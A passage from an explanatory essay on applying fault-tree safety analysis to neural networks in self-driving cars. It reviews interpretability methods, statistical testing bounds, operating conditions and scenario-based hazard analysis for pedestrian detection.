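| ResNet-34, small photographs | above limit | within limit | no |
| DeiT-small, small photographs | above limit | within limit | no |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely pass and vision models frequently fail. The evidence on language models is weaker than this suggests, because the only one tested, BERT, passed on just one of its two tasks. They suggest that BERT keeps the information about each class in a few specific places, while image models spread it over features that many classes share. This may be right, but it does not explain why BERT failed on news stories. They suspect that it failed because, with only four classes,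 each boundary has to cover more, but they acknowledge that the two text collections differ in too many other ways to tell.

The pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. When two components each keep half of the units, an overlap of 0.36 means they share about 53 percent of their units, compared with 50 percent for two halves picked at random. The components are different, but an analyst could not treat their failures as independent. One of the 14 components disagreed with the original on half of its near-boundary inputs, but the combined answer was still usually the same because the other 13 compensated.

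For the camera channel, this method would produce a "pedestrian" subnetwork, a "cyclist" subnetwork and so on. Each would have something like a task, and an engineer could count its errors. But detecting pedestrians would still be a single undivided problem, now handled with half the units. The definition also measures agreement with the original network rather than with the truth, so if the original fails to detect people in dark coats at dusk, a perfect decomposition will too.

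### Circuits and pieces of weights

Other researchers look for the steps of a computation. In this work, a circuit is a small set of connections inside a network that can carry out a task by itself. A common test is to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", where the answer is "Anna". The language model GPT-2 is counted as right if it gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom", so guessing scores 50 percent.

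Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does this task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 possible connections. Each scored 100 percent with everything else switched off. The two circuits shared 96 connections, which is 4.1 percent of the connections that appear in either one.

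A car's camera and radar are redundant because the radar still works if the camera is lost. But when Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from GPT-2, the score fell to 46 percent, about the level of guessing, even though 93 percent of the second circuit was still there. It seems doubtful that the 96 shared connections are vital, like a fuse that feeds two channels, because the researchers also found a circuit of only three connections, and could exclude any one of the three and still find another good circuit. Perhaps the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone. AND and OR gates could not describe that, just as they could not describe the toy network's two clashing repairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are real and affect behaviour, but that each is one of many ways the network could do the task. An analyst who finds one circuit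 and allocates the task to it is therefore choosing one of many possible allocations.

Shared components raise a related problem. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) merged 39 circuits from a speech model, one for each English vowel and consonant, into a system that transcribes two-sound syllables. The merged system got 64.8 percent right, against 66.0 percent when the circuits ran separately. Each circuit has a clear task, and an engineer can measure how often it errs. But simply combining the circuits had worked badly, because a connection that helped one sound could harm another. In the merged system, 99.5 percent of the components are at least partly shared, so a fault tree that treated the 39 circuits as independent basic events would be badly wrong.

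A circuit also depends on the units the researcher uses to describe the network. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces some of a language model's layers with a more interpretable substitute, trained to imitate them, and traces the steps in the substitute. This has made computations in an 18-layer model much easier to follow. The drawback for a safety case is that the parts belong to the substitute, while the car would run the original.

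Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by splitting up the weights themselves. They write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A second network estimates which pieces matter for a given input. The others must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. This demanding rule is good for safety purposes because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either alone changes it, so if we only tested removing them together, we would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

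They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs about 205, or 2 percent, at any one position in a text. Many of the pieces have roles that a person can describe. The table gives the model's loss at predicting the next word or word fragment when different pieces are left on. The last column gives the share of the original training that would have been enough to reach the same loss.

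| Pieces left on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The gap looks larger in the last column than in the loss because models improve slowly late in training. By both measures, the short list of pieces a person might study reproduces the model imperfectly.

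Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for the worst combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. They scored how much the model's predictions changed, with zero meaning no change. The score was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, which means the predictions were ruined by then. They do not think a decomposition should survive every such attack, since a long enough search can exploit faint noise in pieces that normally do nothing. In a fault tree, though, these pieces would be parts that the analyst had left out of every cut set, even though their joint failure brings down the system.

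In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extend the approach to Qwen-3-8B, which is more than 100 times the size of the earlier model. They note that the weights alone do not determine a unique decomposition, so they narrow the choice by tying each piece to the internal signals it reads or writes. This makes the choice of parts less arbitrary, but the parts still have no specification.

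### Training a network to have parts

Safety engineers suggested building parts in long before anyone could look for them in this detail. In the early 2000s, when safety-critical systems used neural networks only to give advice, Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* proposed four criteria for a larger role: the network computes the intended function, its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable as it learns, it tolerates faulty inputs, and it never produces a hazardous output. Kurd and Kelly wanted analytical arguments for these criteria as well as tests. Such arguments are hard to make for an ordinary network because its function is spread across its weights, so they suggested modular networks as a possible remedy.

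In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) proposed tracing each neuron to the feature that activates it. This would replace the rule that engineers must trace each requirement to the code that meets it. They tried their method on a network for motorway driving and only partly succeeded.

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposes two ways to support a safety argument under the car industry's functional safety standard. Engineers would choose concepts that matter for the task, such as "head" or "foot", and find the direction in a layer's activity that best matches each one. They could then write rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", check whether the network satisfies them, and retrain it if not. They could also split the network in two at a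 layer where the concepts are readable and assess the halves separately.

This would let an engineer recognise and count failures such as "the network registers a head and reports no pedestrian". But Schwalbe and Schels tested only the step of finding concepts, by looking for the digit 3 in a small traffic-sign classifier. They scored how closely the area where the network registered the digit matched the digit's actual position, with 1 for a perfect match. The best of their many set-ups averaged 0.47. The classifier was still right on 98.2 percent of signs, so it did not need a clean version of the human concept to do its job.

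More recent methods try to make parts appear during training. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, gave a network four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on one input only. Ordinary training found a solution that mixed all four and unmixed them at the end. The researchers then added random noise to each neuron, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's output. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds on average

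σ² · Σ W² · |h|^α

to the squared error, where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum runs over all outgoing weights W. With α = 0 the noise is the same for every neuron, and the formula is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Mixing then costs nothing extra, and no parts appeared. With α = 1 or 2, a neuron that is busy with one input and has strong connections to another input's output spreads noise where it does harm. Networks with three hidden layers trained this way separated into four blocks. Adding a penalty of this form directly, without any noise, worked as well.

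Qian and colleagues report that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of separate dimensions in the task. A bigger obstacle for the camera is that they designed their task to have four parts, and nobody has a corresponding list of parts for recognising pedestrians.

The most readable parts so far come from networks trained to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on computer code while forcing most weights, up to 999 in every 1,000, to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task is to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it, and its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening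 mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later step copies the kind to the end of the text. To test the circuits, the researchers froze everything else in the model at its average value, which left performance intact, and then separately removed the circuits, which ruined it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's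 signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. A second test worked less well.

### Separate networks in a pipeline

Engineers can also avoid looking inside a network by using several smaller networks with defined connections between them. In a driving pipeline, one network finds the road users, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network trained to go straight from sensor data to steering and braking.

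The braking example has been a simple pipeline all along, which is why its tree could have separate events for the camera, the radar and the controller. If one end-to-end network replaced all three, the expression for the top event would shrink from

T = B + K + C·R to T = B + N,

where N is "the network does not order the brakes". The AND gate has gone, along with the distinction between not seeing the pedestrian and not reacting. To match the old design, N would need a probability of about 2 in a million, and the analyst could no longer build that figure up from two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000. (Whether the two channels fail independently when both contain networks is a separate question.)

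A pipeline also lets engineers state hazards in terms that people use. The motorway network that Cheng and colleagues studied takes as input 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, rather than pixels. They could therefore define a dangerous case directly as one where there is a vehicle on the left and the network's suggested leftward speed is high. They then computed the highest leftward speed the network could suggest in that situation. For five networks of different sizes, it ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second. For a sixth, larger network, the computation ran out of time, but they proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second. These results cover every possible input in that situation, which no amount of testing could do. Cheng and colleagues were surprised that some of the networks met the safety requirement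 and others did not, although all were trained on the same data.

The proof assumes that the list of nearby vehicles is correct. A pipeline therefore moves the hardest part of the problem into the first stage, where a network still has to identify road users from pixels and the specification is weakest.

Advocates of end-to-end systems reasonably object that every connection in a pipeline discards information. A box labelled "pedestrian", for example, leaves out the fact that the person is looking at a phone. Stages can also meet their own requirements and still fail together, as when the specifications allow the detector to miss a pedestrian for three images in a row and the planner to drop anyone missing for two. An end-to-end network can learn to avoid such mismatches because training adjusts the whole network towards the final result.

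A compromise is to train one large network and have it report road users as an extra output. This helps with diagnosis, but it does not make the pipeline's fault tree apply to the network. In a pipeline, the planner cannot respond to a pedestrian missing from its list of detected road users, so the omission is a basic event in the tree. In an end-to-end network, an omission from the extra output is only a warning sign, because braking does not have to depend on that output. The car may brake for someone the output omits, or drive on towards someone it includes.

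### Parts as entries in a fault tree

The answers to the four questions differ a good deal from one kind of part to another.

| Kind of part | Specified task | Recognisable failure | Probability | Nothing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated subspaces (Saha and colleagues) | two functions, named in advance | no | no | no, a remainder also matters |
| Subnetwork for each class (Lee and colleagues) | yes, but as broad as before | yes | measurable, not independent | no, agreement on samples only |
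| Circuits in ordinary models (Chen and colleagues) | yes | unclear, other circuits do the same task | no | no |
| Pieces of weights (Bushnaq and colleagues) | described afterwards | rarely | no | no, "unimportant" pieces can ruin the output |
| Circuits in sparse models (Gao and colleagues) | described afterwards | sometimes | possible in principle | only for the task tested |
| Stage of a pipeline (Cheng and colleagues) | yes | yes | measurable | proved for one hazard |

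The pipeline does best because it treats each network as a single component. None of the methods that analyze a network's internals yet supplies a set of basic events with usable probabilities.

Defenders of this research reply that a partial decomposition can still help to find causes, and that it should not have to be complete, since analyses of hardware never were. The *Reactor Safety Study*, for example, was useful despite its gaps.

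The best evidence for the reply is another of the sparse circuits, which decides whether a list in a program needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the result with a threshold. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will mistake a long nested list for a short simple one, because two opening brackets among 40 symbols give the same average as one among 20. The researchers tried long lists, and the model got them wrong. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

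Unlike in Burton's examples, the researchers reasoned from a mechanism to a triggering condition before any test had revealed the failure. An engineer could then count how often lists in actual programs are long enough to cause the error, and use that frequency as a reasonable probability for a basic event.

I would expect most of the near-term value to lie here, but it supports only one kind of claim.

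A partial map of a network's circuits may be enough to show that the network can fail in a certain way, because that takes only one correct mechanism. Showing that it fails rarely enough requires knowing every mechanism that matters. Unlike an engineer with the drawing of a pump, an analyst cannot say how much of the network the known circuits cover, and cannot assume after repairing one circuit that the network has no other way to make the same mistake.

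The work is also slow. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand, for tasks as small as matching a quotation mark. They hope that automation will help with larger tasks, but accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

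## The case for treating the network as one event with a measured probability

Some safety engineers want to treat a neural network as one basic event with a measured probability. An analyst who cannot take the network apart can still count how often it is wrong. Similarly, an analyst does not need to break a relay down into springs and contacts if the manufacturer can supply a failure rate for the whole relay.

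In the braking example, a miss by the camera channel (C) then comes down to two basic events: a failure of its equipment or ordinary software (E) and a miss by the network (M). The tree becomes

T = B + K + (E + M)·R

and the rest of the analysis works as before. A designer who can accept one miss in 1,000 demands from the camera channel might allow 1 in 10,000 for E and 9 in 10,000 for M. Someone then has to show that M really is that rare.

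### An allowance for wrong answers

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the way engineers set a safety target for a control system. Engineers consider what harm a wrong command could do and assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 accordingly. They treat the controller as a black box, so a neural network gets its level by the same reasoning as a relay-based controller. The levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which recommends against using AI for fault correction above SIL 1. A SIL 1 system may fail on at most 1 demand in 10, and a SIL 4 system on at most 1 in 10,000.

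To show that a system meets its safety integrity level under IEC 61508, developers calculate the probability of hardware failures, which the standard treats as random. It treats software faults as systematic and expects careful development to make them negligible, so software normally gets no share of the numerical allowance for failures. Braband and Schäbe think a learned model's failures should be treated as random, because training fits a function to data, much as a statistician fits a line to points, and a fitted function will sometimes be wrong. They therefore give the algorithm part of the allowance for dangerous random failures.

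Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement, x. The measurements of each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with means m_L and m_R and spreads σ_L and σ_R. The system answers "left" if x is at or below a cut-off z. It can make two kinds of error:

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), the chance that it calls a left object "right"

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R), the chance that it calls a right object "left"

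Here Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u. Suppose only the first error is dangerous. Raising z makes that error rarer but harmless errors more common.

For SIL 1, Braband and Schäbe divide the allowance of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the algorithm. The algorithm's 0.05 has to cover more than α, because the designer knows m_L and σ_L only from a sample, which may have been an unlucky one. They replace each of the two estimates with a pessimistic value that the true one exceeds with probability γ. This gives

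0.05 = α + 2γ,

for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. Adding γ to α means treating doubt about an estimate as if it were a chance of failure, and they note that this requires a Bayesian reading of γ, as a degree of belief.

The following figures are illustrative. The sampled left objects have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the designer knows that the right objects have a mean of 4 and the same spread.

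| Left objects in the sample | Cut-off z needed for α = 0.025 | Harmless errors (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.56 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 2.4% |
| unlimited | 1.96 | 2.1% |

A designer with little data can still meet the safety target, but has to accept a system that makes harmless errors more often.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because they simply assume the bell curves on which the calculation depends. They treat the model as a black box only while engineers set the target, and an assessor must afterwards analyse it in depth. They end with a question about a problem that has two dimensions, far fewer than the millions in a camera image. Given points on a plane that fall into two groups, and no knowledge of the process that produced them, can anyone argue to an accepted standard that a classifier is safe, using assumptions that someone could check in practice? If not,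 they conclude, at least some kinds of AI algorithm are unusable for safety functions.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give another reason for keeping the fault tree. They accept that machine learning brings new kinds of fault, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm, but they argue that such faults can only raise the error rate. The failure is always a wrong output for some input, as in most ordinary software, so they see no difference in the failure analysis.

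This seems right, although wrong outputs differ in their effects, as do the failures of the two amplifiers in the *Fault Tree Handbook*. A network can miss a pedestrian, put the box in the next lane, or report somebody who is not there. The first two errors belong in the tree for "the car does not brake", and the third in the tree for needless braking. Other errors, such as losing a pedestrian in one image out of thirty, hardly matter. A tester has to decide which errors count towards M before counting them.

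### Where the number comes from

The most direct evidence is a test on demands that played no part in training. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian with probability p on each demand. Suppose also that the test demands are independent of each other and representative, meaning that they are a random sample of what the car will meet in use. The chance of getting through n demands without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound for p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

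(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a probability of 9 in 10,000 for M, testers need about 3,330 demands without a miss. If they see one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and they need 5,300 demands. With two misses, the bound is about 6.3/n and they need 7,000.

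The 95 percent confidence level means that a network worse than the bound would show at least one miss in at least 95 percent of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular network is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

Test images can easily fail to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3,330 in under two minutes, perhaps while the car passes the same few people at a bus stop, and those images amount to only a handful of independent demands. The testers also need to know about every miss, but the people who mark pedestrians in the test images overlook some, probably most often in the poor light that also makes the network less reliable.

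Reusing a test causes a different problem. Suppose engineers train 20 networks, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and test them all on the same 3,000 demands. Each has a 5 percent chance of a clean result. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one comes through clean is about 64 percent, and the engineers would be tempted to pick that one and quote its score, although it is no safer than the others. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) warns that evaluating several models on one test set may invalidate the performance guarantee unless developers control the process carefully. The report is from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. In its approach, test results, including performance guarantees and known failure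 cases, feed into the safety assessment of the aircraft system. The developer must also check that the guarantee still holds when the network is moved from the development computers to those on board.

### Bounds that allow for training

A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data that engineers trained it with. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such bounds as safety evidence. The usual form is

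true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

where H is the set of all models that training could have produced, D is the training data, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The inequality covers every model in H at once, so it does not matter which one training picked.

In Kaindl and Kramer's scheme, engineers train the network, measure its errors in controlled experiments and calculate an upper bound on its probability of error. If the bound is too high, they add data and start again. Once it is low enough, they use it, together with the chance that the computer running the network breaks down, to calculate how often the whole system would cause a hazard. They then compare the result with the tolerable rate. Kaindl and Kramer point out that engineers normally calculate no failure probability at all for new conventional software, so in this respect a network might one day have the better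 safety case.

The difficulty is the size of f. For a finite set of |H| models and n independent examples, the simplest bound has

f = √( ln(|H|/δ) / 2n ).

A network with one million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With a million training images, f comes to about 3.3, so the bound limits the error rate to 330 percent, which rules nothing out. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that traditional bounds fail for deep networks because such networks can represent so many functions. Newer bounds take account of what training found, and in one comparison they put networks in roughly the right order, which is useful for choosing between them. But in 2020 their estimates of the error were still wrong by orders of magnitude. For the camera, a fresh test set and the rule of three give a far tighter bound.

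### *Bounding the Black Box*

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems by their overall failure probability. A public authority first decides how high a failure probability it will accept and which disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, the system must cope with. The paper compares this to setting a speed limit, which also implies accepting some number of accidents. The developer must then show that an upper bound on the system's failure probability is below the accepted level, using two statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test after every major update.

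RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies, and records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer on each copy. An Anderson-Darling test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, after a transformation if necessary. If they do, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score will pass a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

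RoMA can report very small probabilities mainly because it fits a normal curve to the scores. Suppose it makes 1,000 copies of an image, and the wrong answers score 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts the chance of reaching it at 1 in a billion. Counting alone would support only 3 in 1,000. The improvement by a factor of three million depends on an assumption about scores that nobody observed. A logistic curve with the same average and standard deviation has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, and would give 19 in a million. With 1,000 samples, the statistical test would probably detect a difference that large, but it cannot detect one that begins beyond the most extreme sample.

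Published checks of RoMA at more ordinary failure rates are encouraging. Levy and Perl report that its estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and, on slightly larger problems, reached its 24-hour limit without finishing. In a test of language models with typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44 percent of disturbed inputs were harmless, close to the true figure of 94.61 percent, even though the scores did not follow a normal curve. However, simple counting also works at a failure rate of about 5 percent, and accuracy at that rate is little evidence that RoMA can accurately estimate a probability of 1 in a billion.

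That is the limit Levy and Perl adopt for their own example, an automatic braking system, taking it from aviation, where it applies per hour. Their formula for the sample size shows how demanding it is. To keep Hoeffding's margin down to 1 in a billion with 99 percent confidence, gRoMA would need

n = ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and that developers might have to abandon networks that are safe enough. Their braking example describes the procedure but includes no measurements from a real system, and they leave a full trial to future work.

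A more basic problem is that gRoMA runs its calculation only on images that the network classified correctly. The result measures how easily a disturbance makes a correct classification wrong, so it cannot serve as the probability of M. If the network misses every pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, the average excludes those pedestrians. A tester would have to measure the ordinary miss rate separately and add it.

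### An average over conditions

All these numbers hold only for the mix of conditions in the sample. The mix that a system meets in use is its operational profile. Suppose the network misses 70 percent of pedestrians in dark coats at dusk, and 1 in 5,000 of all others. In a city where dark coats at dusk make up 1 demand in 1,000, the overall miss rate is

1/1,000 × 0.7 + 999/1,000 × 1/5,000 ≈ 9 in 10,000,

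which just meets the allowance for M. In a northern city in winter they might make up 1 demand in 100. The same network would then miss 72 pedestrians in 10,000, eight times the allowance. And even in the first city, someone who walks home at dusk in a dark coat gets no benefit from the good average.

Testers could easily overlook the pattern, since only about three of their 3,330 demands would involve such a pedestrian. Burton observes that tests on real roads are more likely to find problems that cars meet often. Braband and Schäbe illustrate a related danger with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The four sets have the same standard summary figures to two decimal places, but their graphs look different. In one the points scatter around a line, in another they follow a curve, and in each of the other two a single stray point determines the fitted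 line.

Defenders of the single number can reply that a relay also fails more often in some conditions than in others. Kaindl and Kramer expect engineers to handle a network's operating conditions much as they already handle temperature. The analogy is fair when somebody knows which conditions matter. Engineers have a short list for relays from physics and long experience, but with a network, dark coats at dusk may be just the condition that somebody happened to think of.

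Levy and Perl build the conditions into their formula:

P_total ≈ Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i, and εᵢ is the range of disturbances that comes with it. The conditions are glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. An authority can then set a limit for each, which is a first step towards splitting the operating domain into cells with their own failure rates. The accuracy of the sum depends on the list of conditions and the estimates of how often each occurs.

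Another reply is to stop using the network where its measured probability does not apply. Kaindl and Kramer borrow the idea of an applicability domain from chemical risk assessment, under which a model may interpolate between conditions like those in its data but may not extrapolate beyond them. Outside that domain, the classifier should give no answer. Cima and colleagues likewise say that any guarantee requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development, and Levy and Perl propose a monitor that switches the car to a safe manoeuvre when they do not.

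In the northern city, a monitor that recognised nine in ten of the dangerous dusk cases would bring the miss rate back down to about 9 in 10,000, but the monitor is a new component, and its own misses need a probability too. If it is a neural network, someone has to measure that probability in the same way, under the rare conditions for which test data are scarce. The car also needs a safe fallback for when the camera channel gives no answer.

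### How much testing is enough

For a whole vehicle, testers often count distance driven instead of demands. Suppose the target is at most one collision per 3.85 million km. By the rule of three, the test cars must cover about 11.6 million km without a collision. At 50 km/h, this would take one car 26 years of continuous driving, or 100 cars about three months. A single collision would lengthen the test by more than half, and a change to the network would, strictly speaking, require starting over.

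Deaths are much rarer than collisions. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate as low as about one per 100 million miles. That would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of nonstop driving. They treated the distance as a lower bound because real vehicles will have failures. Strigini (2021) cites this figure to argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, and that engineers must also count what they knew before the first drive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues agree that other evidence may help, but call it an open question how to combine it with test results in a statistically principled way.

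Braband and Schäbe face the same problem in their own field. By their figures, a system needs 3 million hours of failure-free operation to be accepted on its record alone at SIL 1, and 300 million hours at SIL 4, which is about 34,000 years for one machine. Because such records are hard to accumulate, they analyse the model instead.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now routinely drives distances that once looked impractical. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, lists Waymo's driverless mileage for 2024 as 20.9 million miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles. At that rate the fleet covers 11.6 million km in under ten weeks and 275 million miles in seven years. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, or about 7 crashes compared with about 94 expected under the benchmark.

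This is strong evidence about those vehicles on those roads, and it answers the objection that nobody could ever drive far enough. It helps much less with the fault tree, because the crash rate belongs to the whole car, including its sensors and software, and an analyst cannot work back from it to the probability of M. The company also had to put the cars on the road before it could collect the data. Developers can reduce that risk by expanding in stages, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, study how a safe record might support confidence in future safety.

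Burton objects to making "some arbitrary statistic" the goal and asks instead for a structured argument that the car follows safe driving principles in all foreseeable circumstances. An analyst who enters a measured M in a fault tree can accept most of this, because the tree is part of such an argument, and so is the evidence that the test demands resembled real ones.

The fault tree itself offers the best answer to the problem of test distance, because it lets engineers test each channel separately and combine the results. They would need to test the whole car on a million demands without a failure to show that it fails to brake on at most 3 in a million. They need only about 3,000 demands without a miss for each of the camera and the radar to show that each misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities at the AND gate gives at most 1 failure in a million, provided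 the two channels miss pedestrians independently, which separate tests cannot establish.

Salay and colleagues reach a similar position because they doubt that more or better training data alone can ever bring the error rate low enough for the most critical functions. They want redundant pedestrian detectors built on different models and training sets. Braband and Schäbe would put a simple conventional system next to the network to check every dangerous decision and block the bad ones. That suits commands whose danger is easy to recognise, such as a command to exceed a fixed speed limit. But when the network misses a pedestrian, there is no command to block, and the checker could notice the mistake only if it detected the pedestrian.

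## The case for analysing situations and control actions instead of parts

A basic event in a fault tree can be a situation instead of the failure of a part. When the camera network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, an engineer cannot name a faulty unit inside the network, but can describe the coat, the light and the distance. Some safety engineers build their trees from such descriptions. Others start from the commands a car sends to its brakes and steering, and ask which would be dangerous and what could cause the car to send them. Both approaches mostly analyse what surrounds the network instead of what is inside it.

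### Conditions as basic events

The car industry has had a standard for dangers of this kind, ISO 21448, since 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns the risk that remains when no hardware or software has failed. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) explain how the standard's terms fit together in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. A triggering condition sets off hazardous behaviour because the system has a functional insufficiency, a weakness in its design or training. For the camera, the dark coat at dusk is the triggering condition, poor performance on low-contrast images is the insufficiency, and the car driving on is the hazardous behaviour.

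Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that the standard does not explicitly mention neural networks. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, does cover machine learning. The paper sorts the weaknesses of perception networks into five categories: poor generalisation to new situations, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs (such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air) and sensitivity to small changes in the input. These categories are too broad for a fault tree. Poor generalisation could explain almost any missed detection, and lack of explainability is not an event.

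Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving*, describe a way to find narrower ones. They developed it on a design for a car that drives itself on German motorways. Engineers apply keywords such as "too late", "too few" and "outdated" to each of the car's basic manoeuvres, and ask what each keyword would mean there and whether it could cause harm. They then do the same for the input, computation and output of each unit in the car. For every hazard they find, they draw an "environment fault tree", which adds inhibit gates that let a fault pass upward only if a stated condition holds. The branches end at the sensors, where the engineers ask what can interfere with each type, such as raindrops and glare for a camera or reflections from metal for a radar.

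In one resulting scenario, the car enters a tunnel in fog. The fog affects the laser scanner and the poor light affects the cameras. A slower car then pulls in from the left, outside the view of the front radar. No part is broken, and each condition alone might do no harm.

In the braking example, M was the event that the network misses the pedestrian. An environment fault tree could extend it like this:

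- The network misses the pedestrian (M). This happens if
  - the network handles low contrast badly, and the pedestrian wears a dark coat at dusk, or
  - the network handles glare badly, and the sun is low behind the pedestrian, or
  - the network handles partly hidden people badly, and a parked car hides the pedestrian's legs.

Unlike the toy network's weights, the conditions vary from one demand to the next, so an engineer can count how often they occur.

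Kramer and colleagues give each condition i an exposure eᵢ, which is how often the condition occurs, and an error rate μᵢ, which is the chance that it leads to an error when it occurs. The bound for a minimal cut set is the product of all its eᵢ and μᵢ, and the bound for the hazard is the sum of these bounds. They set unknown error rates to 1. They can also work backward from a tolerable hazard rate to the error rates that developers would have to achieve.

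### Deficiency trees and the rover

Broken parts and triggering conditions can also combine. If the radar's cable has come loose, the car will not stop for a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. Analysts who looked only at broken parts would count the loose cable as harmless because the camera is a backup, and analysts who looked only at conditions would count the dark coat as harmless because the radar would still detect the pedestrian.

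In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Marc Zeller of Siemens puts both kinds of cause in one diagram. Zeller starts from component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree. Engineers connect these trees in the same way as the components, and can reuse them in other projects. Zeller adds a new type of basic event, the deficiency, which is an insufficiency together with the condition that triggers it. The result is a component fault and deficiency tree.

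Zeller tried the method on a small rover that brakes by itself. Ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to obstacles, a neural network called YOLO finds pedestrians in the camera image, and another component combines the two. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. The engineers drew a tree for each component, from the brakes back to the sensors, and worked out the minimal cut sets to see where a safeguard was missing.

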